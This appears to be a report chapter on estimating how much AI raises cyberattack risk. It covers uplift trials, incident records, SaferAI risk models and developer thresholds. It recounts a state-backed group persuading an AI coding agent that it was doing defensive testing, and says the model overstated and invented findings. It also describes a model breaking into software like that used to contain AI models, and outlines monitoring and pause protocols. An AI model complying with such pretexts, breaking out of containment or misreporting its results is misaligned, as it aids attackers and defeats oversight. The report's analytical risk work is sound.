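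The change from chatbots to agents probably explains much of the large effect, but the trials also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues gave credit for each weakness found, while Aguirre and colleagues' main result counted only complete attacks. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that rarely refused such work, so safeguards did little to hinder participants. Their situation was closer to that of a criminal who can try different models until one complies.

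Participants with AI took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to test, compared with eight in the other group, although four people accounted for most of the 505. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but an attack that spreads beyond its intended target can do more damage than the attacker planned. These actions therefore affect estimates of harm as well as success.

Studies differ on whether novices or experienced people gain more from AI. In both the Meta and RAND trials, novices seemed to benefit more, though neither result was firm. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, AI brought large productivity gains to experienced teams and weaker results to less skilled ones. The contest compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, but the comparison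 was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose novices succeed at some attack 10% of the time with no help, 20% with web search, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one.

| Baseline | Uplift from the new model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 30 points | How much does it add for someone with nothing else? |
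| Web search | 20 points | How much does it add to what anyone could already look up? |
| Last year's model | 5 points | How much does this release add? |

A developer deciding whether to release the new model mainly needs the 5-point figure, provided that attackers can still get last year's model. A government planning its defences needs a larger figure, because it has to deal with everything AI has added so far. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase. If six releases in a row each add 5 points, the success rate rises by 30 points, even though no single release looked alarming. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each new model with the same old baseline.

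Meta compared Llama 3 with search engines, while RAND compared chatbots with no AI. RAND's follow-up shows how quickly the advantage from a new AI system can change as attackers get better AI. On the hard attacks, the April 2026 agent would give a very large advantage to a novice who has only a 2025 chatbot, but would add little for one who already has a similar agent.

A baseline without AI is also becoming unrealistic. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for this work in the past year, though the survey circulated in security communities and may have attracted AI enthusiasts. If people have come to rely on AI, they may perform worse in a trial that takes it away than if they had never used it, in which case the trial will overstate uplift.

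These trials mostly measure how well one person does against one target. They provide little evidence about whether AI lets that person attack a hundred targets at once, and volunteers can't show what criminals would choose to do. For evidence on those questions, we need records of actual attacks, which bear on the fifth, sixth and seventh linking assumptions: that attackers would use the capability, that it relieves a bottleneck, and that defenders don't cancel the gain.

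### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped a group using its models to spy, in a campaign labelled GTG-1002. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing. The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

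Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from studying targets to sorting stolen data. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about that figure among security specialists. The AI's share is hard to measure partly because work has no obvious unit. If we count commands, a model that types thousands of routine ones does most of the work, even if a person makes every important decision.

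The figure measures labour rather than skill. Taken at face value, it means the same staff could run at most five times as many operations if people still had to do 20% of the work, or ten times as many if they had to do 10%. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

The campaign is good evidence for the fifth assumption, since a capable group chose to use AI for a serious operation. It only partly supports the sixth. Labour may well have been a bottleneck, but the group used mostly open-source tools and got into few of its targets, so it might have breached the same few by hand. The seventh assumption failed here, because Anthropic noticed the group and cut off its access. No company could have done that if the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers.

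### Many patches and few attacks

For most of the following year, the expected wave of attacks didn't arrive. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study due to be presented at a workshop in June 2026. The study found that criminals were experimenting with AI but, as far as the researchers could tell, getting no real benefit from it. The researchers were more worried about legitimate companies adopting poorly secured AI agents.

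In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, Martin reports, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Record patching shows that people are finding and fixing many flaws, but most flaws never cause harm, so attacks need not rise with patches. The patching may also have helped keep attacks from rising.

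The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless expected attacks to grow, partly because an attacker's program can immediately check whether an exploit has worked, while defenders seldom get such a clear signal.

### From a serious flaw to mass harm

Finding a serious flaw may not lead to mass harm. In a hypothetical case, researchers use AI to find two serious flaws in a programming language that most websites run on. The language's developers publish fixes, and some large organisations limit access to their sites until they have installed the fixes.

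Attackers start trying to use the flaws, but a week later nobody has reported mass break-ins. To cause mass harm, attackers also have to find many sites that are still unpatched, get in, and steal or break something of value.

A benchmark for finding flaws would correctly count the discovery as a success. But using that success to estimate that millions of websites had been breached would have been badly wrong, at least for that week. This doesn't mean the alarm was unnecessary. The flaws may have been hard to use on ordinary sites, or the emergency response may have worked. Nobody could tell, because nobody could observe what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning. Some quiet break-ins might also take longer than a week to discover.

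### The rise since September

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs built for authorised security testing that direct AI agents through an attack. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NCSC said some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity.

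None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The NCSC also said that the tools the agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability, yet it described the frameworks as an uplift. Both can be true because the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Murray and colleagues would call most of this uplift "volume uplift". Suppose a group used to make 50 attempts a year and succeeded in 2% of them, which is one success a year. If an agent lets it make 500 attempts, the group will succeed five times a year even if its success rate falls to 1%.

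The rise also did not depend on the strongest models. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Testing whether the newest closed model can break into a hardened network would have been a poor way to predict when these attacks would begin. Evaluators who want to anticipate the next rise should also test cheap models inside the frameworks that criminals already use.

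For now, defenders have some advantages. The frameworks generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It warns that later frameworks may be stealthier.

### What incident records leave out

Investigators mostly learn about attacks that somebody noticed, so attacks by AI agents that don't set off alarms are likely to be missing from the record. This makes the observation that AI attacks are noisy less reassuring.

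Even when a victim notices an attack, it may be hard to establish that AI was involved. A server's logs show the commands it received but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Very rapid attempts suggest automation, but criminals automated attacks long before language models existed. Investigators can be more confident when they recognise a particular framework. The number of recorded AI attacks may therefore rise partly because investigators have learned what to look for.

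AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks. If gangs that carried out 100 attacks by hand last year carry out 100 with AI this year, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 100, but the number of victims may not change. The NCSC's statement is about AI-assisted attacks, so it doesn't show how much the total has grown.

AI developers can see evidence that victims can't, including the instructions an attacker gave the model. But each developer sees only its own service and chooses what to publish. It has reason to publicize dramatic cases, which make its monitoring look good and its model look powerful, and it may keep embarrassing ones private. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that some announcements about dangerous models serve the companies' need for attention and investment. Counts drawn from these reports are also hard to interpret. Malpedia, a catalogue of research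 on malicious software, lists one label for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and 37 for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The earlier report described a single campaign, so the difference is almost no evidence of how fast misuse grew.

Outsiders can't fully check government assessments either. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. The classified material probably makes them better informed than anything a university could produce, but nobody without access to it can repeat the analysis.

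Records of attacks also come out late. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the espionage campaign. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review whose reporting period ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. A policymaker who relied only on last year's incidents would have planned for a lower level of threat than already existed.

The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline, since nobody can rerun the attack on the European Commission with the same attackers and no AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that relates AI misuse to malicious activity. Such a database would help researchers see whether attacks increase after a tool spreads, and whether they increase most among the groups that adopt it. Other causes, such as a war or a newly published security flaw, could still produce the same pattern.

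### Two readings of the quiet months

One explanation for the calm before September is that people had overstated the risk. The Edinburgh study supports this, as does the fact that phishing had not visibly surged earlier, when AI became able to write fluently. On this view, criminals already had methods that worked, and AI barely helped with their bottlenecks, such as collecting ransoms. The familiar weaknesses in the autumn attacks also fit this explanation.

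The other explanation is that adoption takes time. A model may have an ability long before anyone builds it into a tool that ordinary criminals can use, and criminals then have to hear about the tool and learn to trust it. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make threats more frequent and intense in the years to 2027, so a quiet first year did not contradict the forecast. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports the agency's later warning that Britain should prepare for such an attack, which the agency thinks China is best equipped to carry out.

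A quiet period is weak evidence about whether the risk is overstated or adoption is merely slow, because it is likely in either case. Suppose an analyst gives the two explanations equal odds, and thinks a quiet year is 90% likely if the risk is overstated and 60% likely if adoption is slow. After a quiet year, the analyst should raise the probability that the risk is overstated only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a marked rise in the following months is 20% likely if the risk is overstated and 70% likely if adoption was slow. If the rise occurs, the analyst should lower the probability that the risk is overstated to 30%.

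These probabilities are invented, but the autumn evidence favours slow adoption as an explanation for the number of AI-assisted attacks. It is weaker evidence about how much damage they do. If the number of attacks keeps rising while victims' total losses stay flat, attackers have mostly replaced one method with another. If losses grow fastest among organisations that neglect basic security, that will support the NCSC's account, in which attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster.

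## Risk models that turn scores into expected harm

Nobody can directly observe how much harm an AI system adds to cybercrime, so any figure has to come from estimates. The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine SaferAI risk models that convert scores on two hacking benchmarks into yearly losses in dollars. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the harm per success.

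### How the SaferAI models work

The researchers listed combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and kept nine of them. They graded attackers on RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Redirecting an invoice payment |
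| Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Theft and extortion with bought passwords |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and mid-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, shops, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Small-company ransomware | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 staff | Stealing and encrypting files |
| Large-company ransomware | OC3 | Firms with up to a few thousand staff | The same |
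| Small infrastructure | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Causing power cuts |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | A multi-state electricity company | The same |
| Espionage | OC5 | A weapons manufacturer | Stealing designs |

The researchers favoured common, realistic attacks and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them partly reflects this selection.

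For each scenario, they estimated a baseline from police reports, security companies' figures and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. They described the attack as a series of steps from the ATT&CK catalogue, and generally included a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack.

They then reviewed more than 20 cyber benchmarks to find an indicator of AI capability. They chose Cybench and BountyBench, partly because many of the others used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for grading. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For Cybench, they used the time the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the four rankings, and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

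With the tasks in order of difficulty, they could ask experts how likely a given step is to succeed if the attackers have an AI system that can solve a particular task but none harder. Repeating the question with harder tasks links benchmark performance to each factor.

The experts answered in two rounds. In the first, each worked alone and gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave final estimates separately.

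The last step is a simulation. Software first turns each expert's answers into probability curves. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats the draw many thousands of times, with a new random pick each time, to get a range of yearly losses. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves links between the answers, since someone who expects more attackers may also expect larger losses.

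### Ransomware against small companies

The attackers in this scenario are groups of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal service and pay it a share of the ransom. They find a small company with a known, unfixed flaw in an internet-facing system. They then steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money.

To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

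Each percentage can affect the estimate as much as any AI effect. The 40% for stealing and encrypting data comes from one source, while others report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may involve theft without encryption, but using 90% would give about 21 groups and double the estimated harm.

The researchers estimated each group's attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from a group's workload, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the need for a steady income, and chose 200. The 350 figure looks unreliable. It assumes three or four successes per person and multiplies by ten people, but some of the underlying data count successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the same calculation an affiliate can be a whole group. If those counts are group totals, the data support far fewer attempts.

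They put the chance that all nine uncertain steps succeed at 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. It also brings in $165,000 in ransom on average, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers calculated that each group would receive about $2.1 million a year. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates gives $600 million in ransoms worldwide, reasonably close to the $813 million reported for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, while recovery makes up about 80% of the estimated harm.

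The table compares the baseline with two levels of AI. All entries are most likely values, or products of them.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running programs | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
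| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps together | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $211,000 | $186,000 |
| Yearly harm by simple multiplication | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The small improvements at each step compound, so the estimated harm rises about two and a half times with the AI of late 2025. Most of this increase comes from the higher chance of success. Nobody estimated an AI effect for the four steps grouped together, because each was already at least 85% likely to succeed. Their chances still rise slightly because of how the software fits its curves.

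The simulation gives different totals. Its most likely result is $103 million a year for the AI of late 2025, with a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For AI that solves every task, the most likely result is $196 million a year, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Each range leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

The simulated $103 million and the baseline of $102 million come from different calculations, so their closeness doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. If yearly harm has a 60% chance of being $100 million and a 40% chance of being $1 billion, the most likely value is $100 million but the average is $460 million. Multiplying several uncertain factors produces a similarly lopsided distribution, whose most likely value can be far below its average. The simple product of $258 million is fairer to compare with the baseline,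 though it is not a better estimate of harm than the simulation.

### People and language models as estimators

A language model produced the AI figures in the table. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The small-company scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

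In the small-company scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. These differences compound, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

Murray and colleagues therefore think the language model's totals may be consistently too low. One reason could be the instructions, which described one invented specialist as conservative about attackers' abilities and another as risk-averse. The language model also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though, under the instructions, such a system could also solve all the easier ones. But nobody knows the true values, so the human experts' estimates may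 not be any closer to them.

The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts may have found the work confusing or tiring, since one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor.

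Their reasons are more informative than the spread. Some thought that technical skill was not the main obstacle to entering ransomware crime, because one large service, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others replied that newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware without joining a service. They also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

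### What experts infer from a harder puzzle

A smaller study had already shown how differently experts interpret the same benchmark result. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined the step of an attack on a large American company in which attackers develop malicious software and get it to work there. They told experts that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The experts then considered five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI system could solve.

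On average, the experts thought the language models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, their estimates ranged from about 40% to 65%.

The study took place in one two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per puzzle. Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The puzzles always came in order of difficulty, and some participants said this pushed their estimates up.

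The experts worked in two separate groups. The fourth puzzle had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For that puzzle, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The average of the five estimates was 48%, which did not match any expert's view.

The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group replied that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to use a language model effectively, and one of them wrote that "building LLM tools is still hard".

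Discussion may have widened the split. One expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. With so few experts, dividing them into different groups might have changed the results.

Part of the second group's argument has since weakened, because RAND has found that a novice can solve hard puzzles with an ordinary coding agent. The group's point about messy, connected problems still stands, and testing more puzzles would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recognised this in the earlier study and recommended measuring the attack steps more directly, for example with trials that compare people with and without AI.

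In the Chinese trial with Claude Code, people with AI were more than four times as likely as those without it to find weaknesses in the internal network. In SaferAI's small-company scenario, the AI of late 2025 raises the chance of getting through the first three steps by only about half. The trial used a newer language model and had no active defenders, and its participants weren't criminals, so its result can't simply replace SaferAI's figures. But it is a reason to suspect that those figures are too low for current AI agents.

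### Results across the nine scenarios

Estimated risk rises above the baseline in seven of the nine SaferAI scenarios with late-2025 AI, and the estimates are higher still with AI that solves every benchmark task. The largest increase with late-2025 AI is in amateur phishing, where the language model rated AI as already able to help criminals write personalized emails and research their victims.

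Estimated risk fell for large-company ransomware and state espionage. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how it stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation calculates the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

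average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. If the language model's estimate has the same most likely value but a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the average falls to $2 million, even though the estimate includes no reason why attackers would earn less. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the apparent fall in risk is not good evidence that AI hinders spies.

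In some scenarios the increases arise mainly because AI attracts more attackers, and in others mainly because it raises their chance of success or the damage they do. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gain more from AI. Overall, AI helps most with getting in, running malicious programs and causing the final damage, but the pattern varies between scenarios.

In the risk models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of change. The language model's stated reason was that more attempts would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. The NCSC describes the tools used in attacks since September 2026 as fast and cheap to run at scale, which casts doubt on this reasoning. But the NCSC doesn't separate new attackers from existing attackers making more attempts, so the risk models could still be right if new attackers account for most of the rise.

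The researchers also looked for target uplift, in which AI lets attackers take on larger victims. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, where AI increased attacks on small companies much more than on large ones. For electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but successful attacks rose more for small ones.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions without further validation. They think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. These comparisons also need care because the problem with narrow ranges can change which scenario looks worst.

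The estimates assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. The researchers suggest adding a factor for access, which should apply only to the harm that AI adds. In the simple products for small-company ransomware, AI raises yearly harm from $102 million to $258 million. If limited access halved that increase, the total would be $180 million. Halving the whole $258 million would give $129 million, which is wrong because it also halves the harm from attacks that would happen without AI.

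The risk models treat each step as a complete success or failure, which probably makes their estimates of harm too low. If a gang steals customer records but fails to encrypt the files, the model counts the attack as a failure, even though the gang can still threaten to publish the records and the company still has to investigate and repair the damage. The models also leave out new defences, which raises the estimates. The researchers justified this omission by saying that attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

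The two benchmarks are often used to estimate skills they don't test. The researchers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve encryption, and the quality of the encryption might affect whether victims pay. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this purpose. The benchmarks also don't test the ability to deceive people, so the large increase for phishing depends far more on the language model's general reasoning than on any measured skill.

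Turning a total score into a place on the difficulty ranking can also misrepresent which tasks a system can solve. The best BountyBench result the researchers had came from a system using OpenAI's o3, which detected five flaws. These were tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113. The researchers therefore assumed that the system could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

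AI has since come close to the maximum score on at least one of the indicators. The researchers matched the AI of late 2025 to a Cybench score of 55%, but Claude Opus 4.6 has reached 93% with one attempt per puzzle. For the factors that depend on Cybench, the estimates for AI that solves every task are now a better guide than those for the AI of late 2025. But these estimates are the same for Opus 4.6 and the much more capable systems that followed it. Once an AI system solves nearly every task, further progress no longer changes the estimate, even if it greatly changes the risk. To estimate that change, researchers would need to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again.

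### Measuring what an attack costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, from Google DeepMind, analyzes bottlenecks in cyberattacks, focusing on the time and money attackers must spend. For instance, experts can take months to find a zero-day. If AI makes that stage quick and inexpensive, many more people can carry out the attack.

AI can increase risk by making an attack cheaper, even if the attack is no more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack costs a gang $20,000 and has a 5% chance of earning $200,000. The average return is $10,000, so the gang can expect to lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the same attack becomes profitable on average, but a test that measured only the success rate would show no change.

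The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as a statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, they propose tracking the cost of a basket of seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They selected the seven after studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

Those 12,000 cases show where attackers had already thought of using AI. They are weaker evidence of where AI will eventually cut attackers' costs most, because attackers may not yet have tried it for the hardest stages. A fixed basket also becomes outdated if attackers switch to whichever method AI has made cheapest, so the researchers plan to update theirs.

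In their first test, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, 50 private hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including 40% of those about avoiding detection and hiding an attacker's identity, but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. These results don't show how much money or labour an attacker saves. To calculate that, they would also need to know what people spend on the same work and what the AI system costs, including its failed attempts.

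Cost estimates could improve the SaferAI risk models, whose least certain inputs include the number of attackers and how often they attack. Experts currently have to guess both. If researchers knew how much AI reduced the cost of each attempt, they could estimate which attacks had become profitable and for whom. They would still have to allow for other limits on attacks, such as the fear of arrest.

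### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on AI cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. It can combine different kinds of evidence, such as test scores and incident reports, and new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the rest. The paper illustrates the idea with phishing but doesn't propose a single definitive limit.

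A small invented network has two variables, whether AI makes phishing much more effective and how much harm occurs each year. An analyst gives the first a 30% chance of being true, and expects $500 million of harm if it is true and $150 million if it is false, so the overall expected harm is $255 million. A trial then finds that AI-written emails fool many more people. The analyst thinks this result was 80% likely if AI makes phishing much more effective, and 20% likely otherwise. The probability that AI makes phishing much more effective therefore rises to about 63%, and expected harm rises to about $371 million. If a government had set its limit at $300 million, the trial would have moved the estimate past it.

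SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones designed to calculate harm from a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues note that these models can't answer every question a full network could, such as how success at one attack step changes the chance of success at another. A full network could make better use of a report that attackers had succeeded at a certain step, but it would need many more probability estimates. With so little data, most of these would again be expert guesses, and the calculation wouldn't make poor guesses more accurate.

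### Whether a number helps

The best argument for these risk models is that they show where people disagree. Two analysts who both call a risk "moderate" may have completely different reasons. If they instead write down their estimates for the number of gangs, the attempts, the chance of success and the damage, they can see which estimates differ and look for evidence about them. Outsiders can also check the work if it is published, and the doubts above about stolen data and affiliates could be raised only because SaferAI published its calculations.

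Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal ratings to numerical risk assessment, and that this took decades. The comparison supports starting early, but those industries can check many of their estimates against records of equipment failures. No comparable data yet link benchmark scores to increases in criminals' success rates.

The main argument against the numbers is that people may remember "$103 million" and forget the range, whose upper end is about 200 times its lower end. Even that range may be too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty the estimators thought to include. The risk models also don't treat rare disasters separately, though the researchers think doing so would make the estimates more accurate. The nine scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk, because each covers a narrow kind of attack.

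A wide range can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose a government could prevent a tenth of the attacks in the small-company ransomware scenario by helping companies fix known flaws. At the bottom of SaferAI's range for late 2025, this would save about $880,000 a year, so a $500,000 programme would be worthwhile almost anywhere in the range. A $50 million programme would pay for itself only if yearly harm exceeded $500 million. Harm that high is possible on these estimates, but it is well above the most likely value, so the government would need better evidence before funding the programme.

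## How developers and governments act on cyber tests

AI developers usually set a capability threshold at which they will act and test each new model against it, rarely waiting for an estimate of harm in dollars. Nearly all the safety policies that AI companies had published by April 2026 set a threshold for offensive cyber capability, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Governments have mostly required companies to disclose their practices, as California and the European Union do, and have left the technical content to them.

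### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. The thresholds exist because of these potential harms, but the cyber thresholds mostly describe tasks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

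OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model that reaches the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development.

Other policies are worded differently. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have changed their wording since.

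| Policy | What it describes, in brief | Worded as | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | A task, with a reference to uplift | Unaided attacks on realistic networks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack from a general goal | A task | Working attacks on several current, well-protected products |
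| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and harm | Trials with and without the model, plus a risk model |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | A task and uplift, but with no formal threshold | Not defined |
| EU Code of Practice | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering barriers to entry | Harm and uplift | The developer's own risk assessment, against levels it sets itself |

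The wording determines how many of the eight linking assumptions a developer has to defend. OpenAI's Critical level requires only the first three, which are that the test measures the right skill, that it elicits the model's best performance and that its results carry over to real targets. Google DeepMind's wording requires all eight, because judging whether expected harm has risen requires a view on who would attack, what stops them now and how much damage they would do.

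A task is easier to test, but vague words in its definition can remove much of that advantage. If a model breaks into three hardened browsers, reasonable people can disagree about whether that counts as "many" systems. A company can also act without a threshold. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of concerns about the model's cyber capability.

A single model may also be subject to more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI keeps a separate document for models that fall under EU law, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

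### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. Before it knew whether Astra met the threshold, the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of it as an agent, including in training. Failing to rule out a capability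 takes much less evidence than proving it, so a company that acts at that point will seldom be too late, though some of its precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

The Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra, had already slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also built a monitoring system that pages safety, security and research staff about its most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches.

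#### The evidence for Critical

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. By then OpenAI had stopped using the puzzles and known web flaws that it used to test for High, because its models passed nearly all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the harder tests that replaced them. In one, the targets were 22 pieces of software similar to what OpenAI uses internally to contain its models, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

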